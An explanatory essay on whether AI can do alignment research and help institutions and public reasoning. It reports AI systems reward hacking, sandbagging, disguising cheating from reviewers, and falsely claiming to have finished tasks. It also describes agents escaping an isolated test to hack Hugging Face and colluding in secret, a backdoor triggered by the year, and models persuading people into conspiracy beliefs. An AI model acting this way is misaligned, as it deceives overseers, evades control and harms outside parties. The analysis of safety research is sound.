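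AI companies intend to try anyway, mainly because they expect human researchers to be too few and too slow. When OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, perhaps 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI, as Transformer reports in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* By 2025 there were about six times as many, still a small fraction of all AI researchers. In 2023 a team at OpenAI set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align superintelligence. The team later collapsed, but Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, took the idea to Anthropic. He does not think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than people, but he thinks it is much easier to build a model that people can trust to do alignment research as well as they do.

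### Two loops and a sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic too, made a detailed case for this plan in *AI for AI safety* (March 2025). He describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI does research that makes AI more capable, and the improved systems then do that research better. This loop could cause an intelligence explosion. In the safety loop, people get better at handling AI by using systems that are still safe. They can then safely use more capable systems, which help them improve further.

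Carlsmith compares the most capable AI that a developer has built with the most capable AI it could build without losing control. He calls the second limit the "safety range", and disaster becomes possible when development goes beyond it. Carlsmith therefore wants the safety loop either to keep extending the safety range fast enough or to help people hold the capabilities loop back. He lists three "security factors" that AI could strengthen:

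| Security factor | Meaning | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | The ability to develop more capable AI safely | Running alignment experiments, or securing computers that a rogue AI might try to take over |
| Risk evaluation | The ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development would be | Designing tests, or making forecasts that people can later score |
| Capability restraint | The ability to slow or stop development when safety requires it | Finding deals that rivals would accept, or checking that they keep to them |

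The best time to do this work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically but has no realistic way of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions make the sweet spot larger. A system that could escape from a poorly defended data centre might be harmless in a well-defended one, and AI can help build the defences. Slowing down is also more useful during this period than earlier, because AI can work on safety in the time gained. Bostrom's advice to pause once a system capable of AGI exists rests on similar reasoning.

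Carlsmith is unsure that people will benefit much from a sweet spot, in which AI is useful but can't yet disempower humanity. AI may become dangerous as soon as it becomes useful, or progress may be so fast that the sweet spot lasts only weeks. He also admits that people have good reason to distrust developers who race towards dangerous AI and promise to slow down at the last moment. Beyond the sweet spot, people would be relying on AI systems not to want to disempower humanity.

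In an online discussion of the essay, one reader asked whose safety range the model describes. Different companies have different limits, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had raised the importance of multiple actors in an earlier essay and had deliberately kept this model simple. The omission matters because a careful company could stay well within its own limit while a competitor exceeded a limit it had never tried to measure.

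### Work that nobody can evaluate

Carlsmith names three core objections to his plan. The first is that people may be unable to tell whether AI is doing good safety research. An AI might tell its evaluators what they want to hear (sycophancy), find a way to score well without doing the work (reward hacking), or produce something so unfamiliar that nobody knows how to judge it.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith replies that some kinds of research are much easier to evaluate than others. The easiest is research that aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives in to a user's false belief. Ordinary science is harder, because researchers argue about what a result means, but they can run another experiment. The hardest is what he calls conceptual research, where people have no experiment or proof to settle a question and can only think and argue about it.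 Philosophy is his main example. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside this category because other physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is ordinary empirical science. Researchers can run experiments on an AI model at computer speed and look inside it in ways that neuroscientists cannot look inside a brain. He thinks AI can take over this empirical work first, then do a great deal of it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use that AI to reach the right answers. They might have two copies of the AI argue opposite sides while the physicists judge. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on slightly harder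 ones, as evidence of how models might behave on problems too hard for people to mark.

People can also judge the process that produced a piece of work. A detective who hears a detailed alibi considers both whether the story is consistent and whether the suspect could have invented it. For AI, this means studying how a model behaves in many situations and examining its internal workings, so that people have some reason to trust results they cannot fully check.

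The plan requires an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, not a superintelligence. Carlsmith argues that if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this weaker system, and that it is probably much easier to build. But the need for human judgement would still limit the speed of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that people must do a fifth of the work at their usual pace and AI does the rest 100 times faster. The whole project would then be less than five times faster (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8). Capabilities research could still advance faster than alignment research if it needs less human judgement.

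In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the problem is worse than this, because the plan could lead people to release a dangerous AI even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them. They imagine a chain in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe. Nobody can test a powerful system by giving it a real chance to seize control, so researchers have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and then decide how much that reveals about its safety.

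They also have to combine many such results, and can go badly wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five studies each have a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly clearing a dangerous system. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five clear it is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a shared false assumption leads all five to clear it, the overall chance is about 5 per cent, more than 150 times as high. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions because they had the same training.

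Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's to be harder to catch, partly because developers train AI on human approval. Reviewers correct the errors they notice, so the errors that remain are the kind they miss. AI can also go wrong in ways that nobody thinks to look for. A research agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Companies' own tests already show cruder faults. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and in 29 per cent of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Impossible tasks are unusual, but nobody knows in advance which alignment problems are impossible for a given system.

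Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that businesses also need to solve the evaluation problem, since an AI that flatters its users or fakes its results is bad at designing products too. He concedes that a company can retry a failed training run, whereas a mistake in judging a powerful AI safe may be permanent.

The main disagreement is about how much conceptual research people need before they have an automated researcher they can trust. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experiments like those people already run will be enough, with a modest amount of judgement in combining the results. Bowkis and colleagues count combining results among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so they expect undetected errors there as well as in the individual studies.

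### Sabotage and dangerous abilities

The discussion so far has assumed that AI is not working against the people using it. Carlsmith's second core objection is that an AI seeking power would have a reason to do capabilities research well and safety research badly. It could hide errors in its work or deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Ordinary scientific review offers limited protection because it rarely has to deal with scientists who secretly want their project to fail. Sandbagging is especially hard to deal with because rejecting bad research does not produce the good research that the AI withheld.

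Carlsmith first replies that the earliest systems able to do this research may not be scheming. In 2025, he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be. An AI also does not need long-term goals to run an experiment or look for errors in someone else's, so people could divide the research into short, limited tasks. If scheming does arise, they may be able to detect and prevent it with help from weaker AI systems. As a last resort, they could use a system they suspect of scheming, if they check its results rigorously and give it no chance to escape or manipulate anyone. Carlsmith finds this option frightening. He says that people heading towards it should first look for another plan, and that they should use such a system only until they have one they can trust.

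The third core objection is that any AI able to help much with safety would already be able to disempower humanity, so people would have to align it before using it. Carlsmith answers that an AI can be in the sweet spot because its danger depends on its opportunities as well as its intelligence. An excellent researcher who has no access to weapons or unguarded computers cannot do much harm. This answer is reasonable for a system of human ability in a secure laboratory, but less reassuring if a company runs a million copies and connects them to the internet so that they can work faster.

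Some people also worry that alignment research would teach AI about dangerous subjects such as human psychology and computer security. Carlsmith accepts that the research might make AI engage with these subjects much more. But models' training data already covers them, and he thinks the added risk is worth taking.

He has less to offer on the practical objections. AI may become good at capabilities research long before it is good at safety research, there may be too little time to use it once it can do safety research, and companies may not put enough resources into the work. He replies to the last two objections that people must make the time and provide the computing power, staff and money. He thinks capability restraint would remain extremely important even with excellent automated researchers, because trying to finish the work in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous.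 Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few examples of good work for an AI to learn from.

The worry about uneven arrival applies to some kinds of research more than others. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that running alignment experiments takes nearly the same skills as running capabilities experiments, so AI should learn to do both at about the same time. Conceptual research, which includes choosing what to measure, will probably come later because there is no clear signal of progress to train on. People may therefore soon have a huge supply of automated experiments but few good measures for them to improve. If the measures are poor enough, he warns, optimising for them could produce a less aligned system than following the developers' best guess about how to train it. He concludes that there is no need to hurry to automate experiments,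 since that will happen anyway, but that better measures would be very valuable.

### The wrong-order objection

Some critics think the plan fails at a more basic level. Connor Leahy and colleagues wrote in 2024, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that it has an "ordering error", because people need to achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. They say the plan relies on alignment being solved partway through, but nobody explains how, beyond saying that unaligned AIs will help.

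The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said in early 2024 that its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. In their view, people should first enhance human intelligence, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. That would probably take a long time, and AI development would have to stop in the meantime. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that sufficiently intelligent AI will develop goals that conflict with humanity's, and that a superintelligence would easily win the conflict.

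Yudkowsky's argument about evaluation is especially strong. He and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had disagreed for about ten years, and he says the people following their debate could not work out which of them was right, even though both were honest humans. He asks how the same people could judge the claims of AIs, which are in effect aliens and might be lying.

Leahy and colleagues are right if the first AI helper must be as trustworthy as a superintelligence would need to be, but Carlsmith denies that it must. He points out that people can build an AI that does physics research without first making great advances in physics, and they might likewise build one that does conceptual alignment research without first completing that research. They can also restrict and check a system with human-level ability in ways that would not work on a superintelligence. So the plan is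 not circular, but it requires a first system that is both useful enough and safe enough, and no one can show by logic alone that such a system will exist.

Carlsmith also answers several arguments that experiments on weaker systems cannot prepare people for a superintelligence. One is that nobody can safely run the most important test, which is whether the system would take over if it really could. He replies that people often predict behaviour they have not seen. For example, he can hand an acquaintance a kitchen knife, already confident that the acquaintance won't stab him. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because people have thousands of years of experience of handing one another knives and none of superintelligence.

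Another argument is that developers who retrain a system until a test stops finding a problem may only have taught it to hide the problem. Bowen Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning stopped expressing them but went on cheating. Carlsmith accepts the danger but says it is much greater when developers train on a test's results than when they reserve the test for a final check.

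MIRI's alternative also has difficulties. Enhancing human intelligence could take decades, and Carlsmith doubts that governments would hold AI back for that long. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The plan to use AI for safety depends mostly on the third question, and experiments in 2026 have begun to provide evidence about it.

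### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, describes a team of AI agents built from the model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, freely available language models. The behaviours included deception, power seeking, revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document by an attacker.

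Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor, received a score, and shared its findings with the others. The rules barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model or using the test questions.

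The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of good behaviour from 40 to 70 per cent would score 50 per cent, because it achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents had three to five tests for each failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores, found by multiplying *n* scores together and taking the *n*th root. Scores of 80 per cent on two tests and zero on a third give a mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on the easiest test alone. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

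Diario TI reports in *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* that the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For each failure, they also improved behaviour on a test the agents never saw, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate audit, an AI held open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. But when the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the benefit depended on people having already devised several good tests.

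Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a training method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. This does not show that the agents were better researchers, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison either, but as evidence that AI can supply promising methods in large numbers, at about $4 an hour for each agent compared with $150 for a human researcher.

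They also tried something closer to Carlsmith's safety loop, in which one AI helps to align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the results on unseen tests, because Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65 per cent figure. The early version had also received some alignment training beforehand.

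These experiments are good evidence against the claim that AI cannot do useful alignment research until alignment is solved. They are much weaker evidence against the objection that people cannot evaluate that research, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that people already know how to measure. Anthropic announced the research under the title *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Agents cannot work this way on a problem that nobody has noticed or knows how to test for.

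The results on sabotage are mixed. Among 1,601 proposed methods, Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating, or 2.4 per cent. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a lucky score. In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The checks kept all 39 out of the reported methods, and the cheating looks like ordinary reward hacking, with no sign of a long-term plan. But Claude Opus 4.8 acted as researcher, code reviewer and judge of suspected cheating, so the reviewer may have missed the same things as the researcher. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

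### Research without a score

The same model did badly when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two papers that were not yet public. One question, from a group at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how well people can control the characters that language models adopt, a subject close to alignment. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

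They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in rented computers, although most of the project's collaborators had predicted they would get stuck there. The problem was the agents' judgement: they had sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers had started with, but gave up the most ambitious ones after small, inadequate tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their running budget unspent.

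The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by qualifying their claims, when they needed to redesign the study. The reviewer's record is only weak evidence that AI can evaluate research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

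Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had misrepresented their results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This is mild evidence against the sabotage objection. The study strongly supports the worry about uneven arrival, because AI could already do the experiments but not decide which were worth doing. It also partly supports Carlsmith's view that people can evaluate empirical research, because the experts had no doubt that the papers were bad. But the experts had spent months on the same questions, and a thorough review took them days. Even at one day each, a single expert would need about seven working years to review the 1,601 methods from the Anthropic experiment.

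Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions. Companies have since released more capable models, so the weaknesses found in mid-2026 may not be permanent.

### Whether the researchers can be trusted

In July 2026, AI agents pursued a score outside the limits that people had set. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents had communicated through an unauthorised board and that many of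 them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

That motive resembles the cheating in Anthropic's experiment more than a plan to take power, so the incident does not show that the agents were scheming in Carlsmith's sense. They were also being tested on hacking, which makes an attack more likely than it would be during alignment research. But the agents did break into a real company, and an AI does not need long-term aims to cause that kind of harm.

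The incident most weakens the assumption that people can use capable AI safely by restricting what it can do. Carlsmith's sweet spot depends on precautions that work, and here the isolation failed. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The agents also cooperated with each other, which is a problem for plans that use some AI systems to monitor others. If copies of a model can communicate secretly and tend to pursue the same goals, a thousand of them provide much less protection than a thousand independent inspectors.

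Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they act, which has so far given people a convenient way to find out what an AI is trying to do. A person or another AI can read the reasoning. Chen and colleagues searched it for signs of cheating and found one agent describing resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor, though this does not mean that Astra is hiding anything. The change weakens Carlsmith's replies on both evaluation and sabotage, because he relies on understanding how an AI reached a result whenever people cannot fully check the result itself. A more capable model will produce more results that people cannot fully check, so alignment researchers would lose readable reasoning just as their need for it grew.

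## Can AI repair the institutions and public judgement that it strains?

Even if researchers could follow every step of an AI's reasoning, somebody would need the authority to act on what they found. That authority belongs mostly to governments, courts and company boards, whose meetings and votes take time. Technology usually changes faster than the laws and norms that govern it, which scholars call the pacing problem.

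The European Union's AI Act is a recent example. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by purpose, such as screening job applicants or marking exams. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for all of those purposes and many others. Legislators had to write rules for general-purpose models during their negotiations, and the act did not come into force until August 2024.

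*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives several reasons why regulation lags behind technology. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, and can pay enough to attract the best experts. Companies that profit from the existing rules lobby to keep them. Governments also face the Collingridge dilemma. They could easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, changing course is slow and expensive.

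AI worsens the pacing problem by speeding up research. But governing is largely reading, arguing, bargaining and drafting, and AI can do more and more of that work. It might therefore help the public reason, rivals agree and governments act. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt, however, that even superintelligent advisers could fully make up for the slow pace of people and institutions.

### Changing minds with facts

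Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether AI can improve public reasoning, because many psychologists thought people believe them to meet emotional needs that facts cannot address. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. One group then chatted for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of the theory, starting from their own reasons. A control group talked to the AI about something else.

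Belief fell by about 20 per cent. In the first of two experiments, 27 per cent of those who had argued with the AI finished below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Average belief had not risen again two months later. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers that the study had screened participants inconsistently and that its public data contained stray rows (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). Costello and colleagues posted a corrected dataset in September 2026. It has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the fall in belief is still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments, according to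 Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversations at a time to find out why they work. The AI still reduced belief when the researchers warned people that it would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. This supports the argument that AI can supply a remedy, because the conversations work by drawing on broader knowledge than any human debunker could remember.

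The method may also work on new rumours. Researchers tried it within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and soon after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a study of 1,514 adults who believed conspiracy theories about the two events, and reports that AI could counter them. The materials for *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) include a fact-checked account of the Kirk shooting with links to the BBC, NPR and other news organisations. Reporters and investigators still had to establish the facts before anyone could use them to correct a rumour.

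Conversations with an AI that corrects false beliefs do not seem to make people better judges themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found no lasting improvement in participants' ability to tell true claims from false ones, so they would need the AI again for the next rumour. The AI's verdicts are not fully reliable either. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reported that ChatGPT judged about 80 per cent of more than 700 scientific claims correctly, where guessing would get 50 per cent, and sometimes reversed its answer when researchers repeated the question. Newer models may do better. A harder problem is that participants in the dialogue experiments were paid to talk to an AI that would correct them, while people outside a study who believe a false claim can choose an AI that agrees with them.

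### The same skill used to mislead

An AI persuasive enough to talk people out of a false belief might also talk them into one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. In a separate test with professional fundraisers, AI raised the average charity donation by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

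The AI's advantage came from how much information it gave. It wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

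Most of this persuasion had worn off by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The conspiracy experiments found no fading, but they followed people for only two months. They also dealt with claims about events, and someone who has learned that a claim is false has less reason to believe it again than someone who has heard one side of a policy debate has to return to their earlier opinion.

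Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth has an advantage. Nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then told an AI to argue for or against that theory, and in most versions of the experiment they allowed the AI to lie.

| AI model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points out of 100) | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
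|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, AI persuasion was about as effective at misleading people as at correcting them, unless someone built in a preference for truth. An instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by nearly two-thirds and left the corrective effect almost unchanged. When told to promote a theory, a model with this instruction refused in about 15 per cent of conversations, often arguing against the theory instead. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead even without the instruction, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince.

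Accuracy does not fully protect people, because an AI can mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, and fact-checkers can't flag a correct sentence. But truth did have some advantages. When the safeguard-free model argued against a theory, 16 per cent of people shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. Participants also became much less willing to post in support of a theory after hearing the case against it, while the case for it had little effect on what they would post.

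In those experiments, immediate corrections more than reversed the damage, but the researchers had arranged both the lie and the correction. A dishonest campaign will not send its audience to a fact-checker afterwards. Whether AI improves public reasoning therefore depends partly on whether lies or corrections reach people more often, and mostly on the instructions that developers and their customers give it.

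### Forecasts and advice

Forecasting is less open to this kind of abuse, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and lower scores are better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.081 for a group of people with exceptional forecasting records and 0.101 for the best AI model it had tested. It expected AI to catch up around the end of 2026.

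A government with thousands of cheap, reasonably accurate forecasts could notice some dangers sooner, which would help with the Collingridge dilemma. Forecasts are easiest to trust on questions that resolve within months and resemble earlier ones. Questions about a new technology's effects over twenty years do neither, so officials would still be guessing about the effects for which the dilemma is worst.

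Advice is harder to score than a forecast, and a company may have commercial reasons to make its AI's advice pleasant. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. A head of government with a flattering AI adviser in every office could be worse informed than one with no AI.

### Bargains between rivals

Better information could also prevent some conflicts. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that war wastes resources, so there is nearly always a peaceful bargain that both sides should prefer. Suppose two governments dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think they have an even chance of winning everything, each expects 40 from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 40. But if each believes it has a 70 per cent chance, each demands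 at least 60, and no division can satisfy both.

The two governments could correct their estimates by comparing military secrets, but neither wants to reveal its own. An AI might act as a go-between that sees both sets of secrets and reports only whether a deal is possible. Clarke and Whittlestone mention related possibilities, including mechanisms that reward truthful sharing of information and formal languages for writing commitments. Under an assurance contract for nuclear disarmament, for example, each country's promise would take effect only once enough others had made the same promise.

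Physicists have shown that inspection need not reveal secrets. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. Inspectors fire neutrons through it into a set of detectors. Suppose a real warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 450 to another. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads the first with 700 counts and the second with 550. A genuine warhead then brings both to 1,000, so the inspectors see only identical totals. The inspectors choose at random which loaded detectors to use on which warhead, so an owner who adjusted the detectors to suit a fake would probably get caught.

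This needs no AI, but AI could extend the idea to secrets that instruments cannot measure. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model could read both parties' private information, answer only the question they had agreed on, and keep no memory of the rest. Both parties would have to trust the model. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that they could train a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A government would worry that its rival had hidden something similar in the model.

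Agreements to limit AI could also become harder to enforce as training becomes more efficient. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can judge a piece of software, so negotiators might limit the computing power used to train a model. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling to roughly a third of its previous level each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could reach the same performance with about a twenty-seventh of the computing power. Negotiators would have to lower the limit every year to keep preventing developers from reaching that performance, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller data centres.

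Even perfect information does not make promises reliable. In the territorial example, suppose both governments know that one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war next year. The stronger government could demand at least 80 then, leaving its rival with no more than 20. The rival can expect 40 by fighting now, so it has a reason to attack unless the growing power can bind itself not to use its future strength. Rapid progress in AI could cause this kind of shift. Software can carry out an agreed payment automatically, but it can't bind a government that controls the computers it runs on. Rivals may have to make some agreements before anyone knows who will be ahead.

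AI negotiators have mixed results so far. Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, bargained in writing with human players of the strategy game *Diplomacy* and finished in the top tenth of those who played more than once. Meta had tried to make it honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later found that it broke promises and deceived its allies. When Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over consumer goods, stronger models got better prices, and some agents spent more than their budgets allowed. If the same is true in diplomacy, AI would help rivals to reach agreements, but the side with the better model would get better terms.

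### A machine for finding common ground

The best-known experiment on AI and agreement involved citizens rather than governments. Google DeepMind researchers published their results on the "Habermas Machine", named for the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Science* in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes how it works. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses those rankings to simulate an election. Members see the leading statements, vote, and criticise the winner, and the machine then revises it.

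The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56 per cent preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator. The machine also took seconds rather than the minutes a person needed, and groups were less divided afterwards. Its first statements gave minority views roughly proportional weight, and its revised statements gave them somewhat more.

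Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success, which makes the counting rule important. Suppose three people would rate statement A at 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and statement B at 6, 6 and 6. A wins by 20 to 18 if the rule adds up the ratings, but B wins if the rule protects the least satisfied person. There is no technically correct answer, so whoever sets the rule makes a political choice for the group. If the rule is public, people can at least argue about that choice, which they cannot do with a human mediator's private judgement.

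Critics object to the aim as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with free deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not treat consensus as the goal. People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system produces, so experience might change their minds.

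The developers repeated their result with a demographically representative British sample, but most of the evidence for this machine still comes from them. Simpler tools have had more practical use. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed and voted on ideas for the area's future through an online platform called Pol.is. AI from Google's Jigsaw unit helped summarise about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes. Far more people took part than would in a town meeting, but they were looking for ideas they shared and did not have to settle who would pay for them.

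Reading and replying still take time, and *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit on such systems. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would allow millions to take part, but a representative could hear the other side without the citizen hearing it. The Habermas Machine's groups became less divided after their members had read and answered one another's views themselves.

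### AI in government offices

Public bodies are buying frontier AI quickly. The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered its models to federal agencies for a dollar.

The benefits are less clear. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade examined its own trial more closely and found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Staff wrote summaries faster, but those who used Copilot to analyse spreadsheet data worked more slowly and made more mistakes. Both trials used models that are now old.

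AI does better on narrow tasks with a clear standard. In 2025 the British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and its results closely matched those of officials. The same technology also lets a lobby group submit thousands of differently worded letters, and a tool that sorts responses by theme doesn't show how many real people wrote them.

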